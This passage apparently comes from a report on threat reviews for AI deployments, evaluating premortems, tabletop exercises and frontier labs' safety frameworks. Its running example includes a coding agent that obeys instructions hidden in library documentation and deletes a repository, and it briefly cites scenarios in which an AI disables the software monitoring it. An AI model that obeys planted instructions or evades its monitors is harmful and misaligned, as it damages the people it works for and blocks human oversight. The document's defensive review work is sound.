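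EFCOG's records come from 39 real premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. Each lasted about three hours and produced 32 risks on average. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from later reviews that went through each part of the project in turn. EFCOG considers this a success, and it is a good result for such a short session. But the premortems were held first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed, and the risks found later were about as likely to be serious. A team that stopped after the premortem would have missed at least a quarter of the risks it eventually registered.

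In 2019, Klein, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson complained in a paper that Wall Street firms were misusing premortems and so depriving them of their power. Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, a podcast episode with the three of them, presents the paper as a detailed guide to running the exercise properly. They are probably right that many firms use the name for something much weaker. But their complaint also makes the method harder to judge, because its supporters can explain a disappointing result by saying the session was not a proper premortem. An organisation can avoid this problem by writing down the procedure beforehand and having an observer note which steps the team skipped.

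### Assigned critics and real dissent

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan in a meeting. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. This held even when the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

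Appointing a devil's advocate may still be better than having no one challenge the group. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only received an expert's recommendation. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement did more than an appointed critic to stop business groups from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice. These findings are compatible, and a company should appoint a devil's advocate only when it can't find someone who really disagrees.

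In the coding-agent session, the facilitator can use the written answers to see who disagrees. Before the others speak, she can ask someone whose answer nobody else gave to explain their reasoning. If all the answers match, she could bring in someone from outside the project. EFCOG recommends inviting such "wild card" members because they tend to challenge the status quo.

Dissent is riskier in an office than in a laboratory, because it may annoy the person who decides on promotions, while laboratory participants may never meet again. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems on US national security plans, feared that the results would leak to the press or Congress, and that some participants would use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. They therefore held their sessions quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. A threat review has to keep a record so that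 each finding has an owner and a due date, but it could leave out who raised the finding.

### Accountability

People also answer differently when they expect to justify themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability improve judgement. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience

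- whose own views they don't know,
- that wants an accurate answer,
- that is interested in how they reached it,
- that is reasonably well informed, and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

People tend to agree with their audience if they know what it thinks, and to look for better defences of what they said if they have already committed themselves. Tetlock showed in a 1983 experiment that timing matters. People read the evidence from a criminal case and judged the defendant's guilt, and most gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not make this mistake, but finding out after reading the evidence made no difference.

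These results are evidence against the common practice of having a team present its finished review to a manager who everybody knows wants to launch. The head of engineering did better by announcing in advance that she would not start the trial while any question about containment remained open. She could also keep her opinion of the sandbox's safety to herself, and tell the team at the start that a security engineer from another department will ask for the reasoning behind each answer.

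Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that accountable people paid more attention to irrelevant details as well as relevant ones. Accountability also can't supply knowledge that a person lacks, so an engineer who has never heard of the package server won't remember it just because somebody is going to question him.

Researchers also disagree over whether to hold people responsible for their reasoning or for their results. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2017 that, in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable only for their methods. Those accountable for their methods shared knowledge more effectively, and combining the two kinds of accountability brought some of the benefits of each. Unlike forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, reviewers of a rare disaster may never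 find out. The follow-up checks partly make up for this. On Wednesday, the team can see whether the infrastructure engineer's request gets out of the sandbox and compare the result with what each member wrote down beforehand.

### Structured techniques from intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies have tried to make their analysts' reasoning more rigorous with procedures called structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations in a table against the evidence, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The technique is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In a threat review, the competing explanations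 could be "the sandbox is closed" and "the sandbox is open and nobody has noticed". An absence of alarms fits both, so it would not help the analyst choose between them.

The idea is sensible, but the tests have been disappointing. In a 2008 study of 24 people, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the technique reduced confirmation bias only in those without experience of professional analysis. In 2018, David Mandel and colleagues compared intelligence analysts recently trained in the technique with analysts from the same cohort who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues reported that analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps, and that it might increase inconsistency and error. The last two papers appear to draw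 on the same 50 analysts, so they should not count as two independent failures.

Mandel and colleagues got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. A review team could do the same with its members' final estimates after discussing why they differ.

Structure can also cause a team to drop an important point. In Potts and colleagues' workshops on blood-thinning drugs, facilitators took each group step by step through a diagram of the clinic's work. One group asked whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier safety work had identified as a central problem. The question did not fit the structure, so the group set it aside, and it never reached the final list. Communication with family doctors was largely missing from both lists because the diagram covered only what the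 service controlled. A facilitator who walks a team through a scenario should keep a separate list of points that don't belong to any step and return to it before the session ends.

Training to reduce the underlying confirmation bias has produced a more encouraging result. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 people who assess national risks for a European government and 118 master's students. The training took about 40 minutes and included an explanation of biases and a group exercise called Carter Racing, a disguised version of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the usual version, participants decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day after a series of engine failures. They first see data only from the races in which the engine failed, and temperature seems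 not to matter. Data from the races without failures show that it does, but participants have to ask for them.

Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, but the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions on average. Everyone received the training, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. The experiment also did not follow the analysts back to their work. The exercise is nevertheless close to what a threat review needs because it uses an anonymised incident to teach people to ask for missing evidence. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found no relation between how biased people thought they were and how biased they were, so an engineer's assurance that he has considered the matter objectively is weak evidence that he has.

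### Why a detailed scenario seems likelier

One danger of scenario-based reviews is that imagining an event makes it seem more probable. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did, although the exercise had given neither group new information.

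The effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Imagining familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, made the students think they were more likely to catch it, while imagining strange ones, such as an inflamed liver, made them think it was less likely. A team could therefore worry too much about a stolen password and too little about an agent that does something no employee would do.

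Fischhoff and Beyth found that people who learn that an event has happened tend to see it as more inevitable than it had seemed beforehand, an effect they called "creeping determinism". A team that hears how a past incident ended may decide that the warning signs were obvious and that it would have noticed them. The facilitator can stop the account before the outcome and ask what the team would do next.

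Adding detail to a scenario can make people overestimate its probability. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are suspended. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, so the longer story is easier to believe.

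The same error could distort the review of the coding agent. Suppose one group estimates the chance that the agent deletes the company's code repository during the trial, and says 2%. Another group reads the scenario in which an outsider hides instructions in a library's documentation and the agent follows them, and says 5%. The second figure can't be higher than the first if both are right. Now suppose that the true probabilities of the steps, each given the ones before, are 0.05 that an outsider takes over an approved library, 0.5 that the package server fetches the new version, 0.4 that the agent obeys the instructions, and 0.5 that its account has permission to delete the repository. The probability of the whole scenario is

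0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

If there is also a 3% chance that the agent deletes the repository by accident, the total is about 3.5%. The second group has overestimated its scenario tenfold, while the first has underestimated the general danger. These errors affect which safeguard the company chooses. Requiring approval for each new version of a library would reduce the risk by at most 0.5 percentage points, while revoking the account's permission to delete the repository would remove nearly all of it.

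People make fewer of these errors when they think about numbers of cases. In Tversky and Kahneman's question about men who had had heart attacks, about 65% of people committed the fallacy when asked for a percentage, compared with about 25% when asked how many men out of 100. The facilitator might first ask, "If a hundred companies ran this trial, in how many would the agent delete the repository?" and then ask in how many of those cases an attacker would be responsible. Considering other outcomes also helps. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who had explained one outcome became less attached to it after explaining a second plausible one.

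Contradictory evidence can lead to a similar mistake. *Temporal explanations* (Kelly and Khemlani, 2023) reports that when accounts of a sequence of events conflict, people prefer a story that explains the conflict to the simpler conclusion that one of the accounts is wrong. If the engineer remembers testing the sandbox after the package server arrived, but the change log puts the test first, somebody will probably suggest a way for both to be true. The team should look for a record of the test before accepting that explanation.

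The premortem probably relies on some of the same psychology. A team that has just imagined a disaster may lose confidence partly because it imagined the disaster, whether or not it found a flaw. The reasons the team lists are therefore more useful than its loss of confidence, and they are most useful as things to check.

### Which session rules the results support

The ratings below show how well the evidence supports each rule for a deployment review, so they account for differences between the experiments and such a review.

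| Rule | Support | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Write answers alone before discussing them | Fairly strong | Many experiments on the number of ideas, fewer on their quality |
| Estimate the general harm before reading a detailed scenario | Fairly strong | The error is well established, but nobody has tested this remedy in reviews |
| Tell the team in advance that an informed outsider will ask for its reasoning | Moderate | Many experiments, mostly in laboratories |
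| Seek out people who really disagree, and appoint a critic only if there are none | Moderate | Small groups with little to lose by dissenting |
| Say that the harm has happened and ask why | Moderate for more reasons, weak for better ones | Gallop had few teams, and a worst-case question sometimes does as well |
| Ask what the team could have done about each outside cause | Weak | Follows from Gandhi and colleagues, who did not test it |
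| Score competing explanations in a table of evidence | None for accuracy | Trained analysts did no better |

A threat review depends most on asking what evidence shows that a safeguard works, and none of these experiments tested that question. Carter Racing comes closest, because its participants have to notice that they have seen only part of the data.

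## Evaluations of tabletop exercises

Hospitals, ambulance services and public health agencies have published many evaluations of tabletop exercises. Most of the exercises rehearse the response to a disaster, so the results are more relevant to who would stop the coding agent than to whether the sandbox is closed.

### From enjoying an exercise to doing better in an emergency

Many evaluators sort their results into four levels that Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959 for judging training: how participants react, what they learn, whether they behave differently at work, and what the organisation gains. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, added a fifth, for how well people perform during the exercise itself. They found 13 studies of tabletop exercises about treating large numbers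 of casualties before they reach hospital. Applied to the coding agent, the levels look like this:

| Level | Example | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | The engineer on call says the session was useful | 10 |
| Learning | He knows that he may stop a run without asking | 10 |
| Performance in the exercise | He says he would stop the run when the facilitator describes an alarm | 8 |
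| Behaviour | He stops a run when a real alarm sounds at two in the morning | 2 |
| Results | The company suffers less harm | 3 |

The "results" in these studies were often modest. In one study, they included repeat runs of the course, refresher meetings and activities for former students. In another, hospitals developed measures of their own readiness during a two-year follow-up. Only one of the 13 studies followed people into a real emergency. Prashanth and colleagues warn against treating this gap as a failure of the exercises, since disasters are rare and hard to connect to a single day's training.

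Participants usually like exercises, but a well-liked exercise doesn't necessarily find important gaps. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed afterwards that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (Dausey and Moore, 2014) describes 12 exercises with 558 participants in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, who gave the exercises their lowest ratings for identifying key gaps. Finding gaps is the main purpose of a threat review, and participants can't judge this well because they don't know which gaps they missed.

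Participants' confidence is a particularly awkward measure to borrow for AI threat reviews. Confidence may help an ambulance crew, which loses time if it hesitates, but a team that has just found a flaw in its sandbox should be less confident than it was before the review.

Knowledge tests are more objective, though they have problems too. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) describes a study in which emergency doctors scored 49% on a quiz about sorting patients by urgency before their training and 73% four months after it. But only 14 of the 42 doctors took the later quiz, and they may have been the keenest. In another study, staff at a children's emergency department practised for about seven minutes a week over 26 weeks. They completed more of the critical actions over time, but didn't complete them significantly faster.

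An exercise can also expose a problem that nobody then fixes. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) examined 22 published exercises and found that 13 of the papers (59%) reported actions that the organisers had taken or intended to take. The share of exercises that changed anything could be lower, because the figure includes intended actions, or higher, because a hospital may revise its plan without publishing the fact. Ledbury and colleagues think the papers paid more attention to running the exercise than to learning from it, perhaps because a realistic scenario takes so much work that running it comes to seem like the goal. Nineteen of the exercises were live, with people acting out the response, and only two were tabletops. Tabletops take less preparation, so they may suffer less from this problem, but two examples are too few to tell.

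### How far to trust the evaluations

Two more reviews cover fields closer to AI governance. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, looked for lessons on how to design exercises for public health agencies. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, looked at exercises on cybersecurity and the running of computer systems. All five reviews found weak evidence:

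| Review | Search ended | Studies | What the studies mostly reported | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledbury and colleagues | September 2019 | 22 | Lessons and follow-up actions | No randomised trials |
| Vykopal and colleagues | July 2023 | 14 | Exercise formats and organisers' experience | Six evaluated the exercise, none with specific research methods |
| Chambers and colleagues | June 2024 | 15 | Participants' feedback and organisers' reflections | Six met more than half of the quality criteria |
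| Baxter and colleagues | July 2025 | 17 | Knowledge, skills and confidence | About 88% at high or very high risk of bias |
| Prashanth and colleagues | May 2026 | 13 | Reactions, learning and performance in the exercise | One randomised trial; no formal quality assessment |

The lack of control groups is the most serious weakness. If staff score higher after an exercise, the exercise may have taught them something, or they may have become used to the questions or read up on the subject beforehand. Fourteen of the 17 studies in Baxter and colleagues' review were at high risk of this kind of error. Baxter and colleagues still call such training "an effective method" of preparing health workers, but they also concede that the evidence can't support definitive recommendations, which is the more defensible conclusion.

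Many organisers also evaluate their own work. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, developed, conducted and evaluated 31 exercises with American health departments. Most of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed describe a single exercise, often with reflections by its designers. Organisers' observations are useful because they know best what they meant to test, but they may not notice, or want to report, how they affected the exercise. One paper in Vykopal and colleagues' review studied the mistakes of facilitators, who can misdirect a group by saying the wrong thing or failing to step in.

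Chambers and colleagues still draw some sensible advice from this material. Organisers should choose one main aim, because an exercise meant to both teach people and grade them may do neither well. They should ask for a decision at a particular moment, such as whether to close the schools now, instead of inviting general discussion. The debriefing should include people with the power to make changes. This advice comes from experience, and nobody seems to have compared exercises that follow it with those that don't.

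Only one of the 14 papers on cybersecurity proposed a structured way to score participants. Before the exercise, the organisers define the behaviour they hope to see, and observers then record how timely, accurate, relevant, complete and cost-effective each response is. In a threat review, the facilitator could similarly write down beforehand what a well-supported answer about the sandbox would contain, and an observer could then mark which parts the team supplied.

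### The Manchester Arena bombing

The study that covered a real emergency was possible because a bombing followed two exercises within three months. Health services in Greater Manchester held the exercises a week apart in March 2017. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop in which 108 people, mainly commanders, discussed how to care for about 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates ran in real time. Ambulance services used a draft plan to distribute 187 simulated victims of a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport among the region's hospitals, which practised receiving them. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

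*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who hadn't, with average ratings of 3.61 and 3.06. This was the only clear difference among 18 comparisons of how the two groups saw the response. The two groups rated their own performance on the night almost the same, with averages of 4.06 and 3.94.

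That result could mean that the exercises made people feel ready without improving their performance. Or the exercises may have helped both groups, who worked side by side. Some people who had missed the exercises said they were glad to have colleagues who knew what to do. If one trained doctor improves a whole team's work, comparing her with her teammates will hide the benefit. Self-ratings are also a crude measure of performance.

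The interviews are more persuasive because some of the 21 interviewees described specific decisions. One said they had learned from Socrates to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and that this changed which patients went to surgery that night. Another said the health services would not have used the new, still unfinished distribution plan if Socrates had not shown that the hospitals could cope with the numbers the plan assigned them. Staff had also used the two months between the exercises and the attack to fix problems, including one with blood supplies.

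Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. That is too strong, because the evidence of the exercises' effects is responders' own accounts, and people chose whether to take part. Three of the five authors had worked in the emergency response department of Public Health England, the agency that helped with the exercises, though not on the teams that delivered them. The interviews still make it likely that the exercises changed some decisions. Nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted. One responder, who panicked for a few minutes before finding an instruction card and relying on the training, wasn't sure the training would have worked six months later.

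The contrast between the two exercises may be the most important result for threat reviews. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to how they responded. Only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop, said the same (38%), and three of those five had attended both. The numbers are small, and the people who attended Elsa had different jobs. Prashanth and colleagues include this study in their review of tabletops, but the scenario they list for it is the one from Socrates. So the best evidence that a "tabletop" helped in a real emergency comes mostly from Socrates, where people did more than talk.

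### The US government's AI exercises

The most prominent early AI exercises were CISA's two tabletops. The first took place on 13 June 2024 (law firm Akin Gump, *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, 2024). In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents (CISA, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). CISA released the finished playbook on 14 January 2025 (CISA, 2025). It gives companies that develop or use AI a voluntary procedure for sharing security information with the agency and its partners.

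In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), an official said the first exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies after an AI incident, and helped companies work out whom to contact in government. This benefit is modest, but it doesn't depend on whether the imagined attack was realistic. Unlike many of the hospitals in Ledbury and colleagues' review, CISA also turned its lessons into a written plan and then tested it. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* praises the result as "practical, actionable", though Cisco took part in the exercises and so was partly judging its own work.

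Other conclusions resulted more from how CISA had framed the problem. Its stated objectives were largely about sharing information and working together, so the exercises unsurprisingly led to a playbook on those subjects. In *Thoughts*, a participant who blogs as josephtlucas called the first exercise valuable but found "information sharing" too broad a problem. Companies may already have ways to share information and decide against using them because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. A tabletop exercise is unlikely to reveal this, because disclosing an imaginary breach doesn't expose a company to the lawsuits or loss of customers that could follow a real disclosure.

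The same participant asked whether AI security incidents are so different from other security incidents, and suspected that existing procedures in fields such as finance and healthcare could be adapted. Designing an exercise around a special AI incident presupposes that they are different. CISA could have tested this by giving one group the AI playbook and another its ordinary procedures for cyber incidents, then comparing how they handled the same scenario.

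Publishing a playbook counts as a changed plan, which many exercises don't produce. To find out whether the playbook changed behaviour, CISA would need to know whether companies now report AI incidents sooner or in more useful detail than before January 2025.

### RAND Europe's exercises with government officials

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research institute RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of the Cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released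 an equally capable model with few safety constraints and open weights. Anyone could download and run it, so the government could no longer limit the danger by pressuring one developer.

The officials' difficulties were partly real and partly written into the story:

| What happened in the exercise | What the scenario supplied | What to check in the real government |
|---|---|---|
| Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis | Attacks of growing concern but uncertain status | Whether a written threshold exists, and who knows about it |
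| Agencies couldn't tell which systems to protect first | Attacks on a large scale | Whether anyone has assessed how exposed those systems are, and when |
| The government relied on the developer's own account of the risks | No trustworthy way to assess the model independently | Which public bodies can test such a model, and what access they have |
| Acting against the developer was politically costly | Public money and support for the developer | Whether the government has a similar stake in any AI company |
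| The government lost its leverage in the second turn | An open-weight competitor | Which defences work without a developer's cooperation |

The most convincing finding is the missing threshold. The scenario's design could have made the crisis ambiguous, but officials could still have cited a rule if they knew one. Perhaps such a rule exists and only specialists have heard of it. The finding would still matter, because a rule that senior officials don't know about won't help them in the first hours of a crisis, but the government would only need to tell people about the threshold rather than agree on one.

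The officials wanted an independent ability to evaluate AI models. This recommendation may well be right, but the exercises are weak evidence for it, because the scenario gave the officials no reliable assessment and then showed them what it was like to lack one. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercises, is also a government body that evaluates AI models. The finding that open-weight models are hard to control may well be right too, but the exercises are weak evidence for it, since the second turn was meant to show this.

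Similar results in three countries are weaker confirmation than they might seem, because the three groups had the same scenario and the same organisers and so shared any blind spots. The same problem arises in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which reports four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. Repeating the scenario can show how much the results depend on the participants, but not how much they depend on the scenario itself.

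The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) gives a clearer example of a conclusion that the organisers had built into the exercise. In April 2025 the institute gave participants in Washington incomplete and ambiguous intelligence about an AI laboratory that might have lost control of a system, and made them respond under time pressure. It concluded that current ways of handling crises may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats, but the organisers had chosen both the speed and the ambiguity. One participant's remark that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events is potentially more useful, because somebody could check it by asking the agencies concerned.

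Designers can build less into an exercise by letting participants supply the problem. A paper in Vykopal and colleagues' review argues that designers tend to make a messy problem manageable before anyone else sees it. It recommends asking participants to bring problems they haven't solved and work on them with their existing plans. In RAND Europe's exercises, each official could have brought one decision that no ministry is clearly responsible for. In the coding-agent review, the engineer on night duty could bring the alarm he least knows how to handle.

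The officials in RAND Europe's exercises did consider prevention when they discussed protecting critical systems and restricting access to the model. But a threat review of FlowGPT would begin before its release, with reviewers asking the developer what would keep criminals from using it.

### The case for holding them anyway

Exercises can reveal some gaps with little effort, and the weaknesses of the research matter less for those gaps. The coding-agent team didn't need a control group to establish that nobody on call had clear authority to stop a run. A control group is also unnecessary for finding a missing phone number or a threshold that nobody can state. These gaps are in what people know and have agreed, so asking them is a direct test, as long as the right people take part.

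Tabletop exercises can be inexpensive, and Vykopal and colleagues point out that organisers can run them with pen and paper. A three-hour session for six people takes 18 hours of staff time plus preparation, much less than a two-week trial of an agent that could damage other people's computers. It is less clear whether exercises are better value than other ways of finding the same gaps. Several studies in Baxter and colleagues' review describe their exercises as cost-effective without comparing them directly with alternatives. A manager could find some of the decisions that nobody owns by sending round a list and asking who is responsible for each. In a meeting, though, people hear each other's answers and notice when they conflict.

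A satisfactory answer in a discussion is weaker evidence than an unsatisfactory one. Ledbury and colleagues give the example of staff who only pretend to fetch the key to a cupboard during an exercise, and so never learn that they don't know where it is. The engineer on call may sincerely say he would stop the run, even though his password has expired or the stop button no longer works. The group would find out only by having him try. This is why the coding-agent team's third finding ended with a practice run at night.

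AI developers can safely stage many of the events they worry about, whereas a hospital can't arrange a bombing to see whether its training worked. Developers can therefore measure behaviour, and even use a control group. A company with 20 similar deployments could draw lots to decide which ten teams hold a review this month and which ten wait until next month. After the first group's reviews and before the second's, someone who doesn't know which teams have had their review would set off an alarm at night in a practice run for each team, and record whether anyone stopped the run within ten minutes.

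With so few teams, the trial could detect only a large effect. Even if nine of the ten reviewed teams stopped the run and only four of the others did, the difference would narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level, so several companies would probably have to combine their results. The trial would also measure only how well people respond to an alarm. To learn whether reviews improve prevention, the tester would have to test the sandboxes too.

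## What AI developers disclose and what regulators require

Outsiders learn about AI developers' threat reviews mainly from safety frameworks, the companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Most of these frameworks include threat modelling, a structured exercise for identifying extreme risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Experts trace how a model could contribute to a disaster, and the company then tests whether the model has the abilities it would need. Like any capability evaluation, these tests do not show whether the safeguards around a particular deployment would hold.

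### Who takes part and who can delay a release

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes the company's threat-modelling exercises in some detail. Meta introduced the second and current version on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Meta holds the exercises periodically but does not commit to an interval. It also holds them when a model seems likely to contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or when new abilities may bring new risks. The exercises are usually workshops with experts, including outsiders "where relevant", and Meta then designs tests for any new scenarios they identify.

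Once safeguards are in place, Meta assesses the remaining risk before release. It usually does this through another threat-modelling exercise, which considers test results, checks on the safeguards and reported incidents with other relevant models. This exercise is probably the closest thing in the published frameworks to a scenario-based threat review. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards, so a finding can delay the release if one of them acts on it.

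Meta publishes only outlines of its scenarios, such as one in which an AI system disables or corrupts the software that monitors it. Meta withholds the individual steps while it works out how to balance transparency and security. Withholding them is a reasonable precaution for biological weapons, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a scenario is specific enough to walk through. Meta also limits its framework to harms that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. If an agent broke into a few strangers' computers through a package server, the harm would probably not qualify, and Meta would have to catch it through another process.

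Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out its threat models, the evidence about its AI models and the state of its safeguards. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Internal experts write the Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page.

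A full external review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Anthropic could therefore have met its own threshold without having a model that triggers the compulsory review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request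 a review even when none is compulsory.

The timing also makes external reviewers less likely to influence the current decision than the next one. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments will normally arrive after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic wants to move the external review earlier.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a threat review done only as a formality would easily pass.

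Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Other companies could copy this format, which gives critics specific claims to challenge. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, though Claude may share the blind spots of the models it is judging.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, covers what Californian and European rules require. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*,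 OpenAI develops risk scenarios, consults outside experts where it considers this appropriate, and does not deploy a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

OpenAI also writes down why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. This document would be an excellent starting point for a threat review because it is close to a list of critical assumptions. For example, if OpenAI considered an agent safe because its monitor never stops, the facilitator could ask what happens during an update.

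Google DeepMind's policies are less clear about who decides. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a provision that corporate bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which of these bodies, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft pledges to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this framework among 12 company policies with provisions on accountability and updates. These provisions describe who answers for a decision, but they don't establish that anyone walks through a scenario beforehand.

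Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had halted development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework as its Astra model approached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. That conclusion came from tests of Astra's capabilities. It shows that OpenAI acts on some safety evidence, but not that a scenario session would have had the same effect.

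### What the ratings measure

Two organisations have graded the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

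Finding previously unknown risks is one of the main reasons to hold a scenario workshop, but most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for them. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. The researchers also object to phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. The scores reflect what companies have written down, and the researchers caution that actual practice may differ, so a company's reviews could be better or worse than its documents suggest. Anthropic and Meta have rewritten their frameworks since the scoring.

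The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, covers nine companies and more than their frameworks. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Microsoft was not included. The other four companies received these grades:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
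| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |

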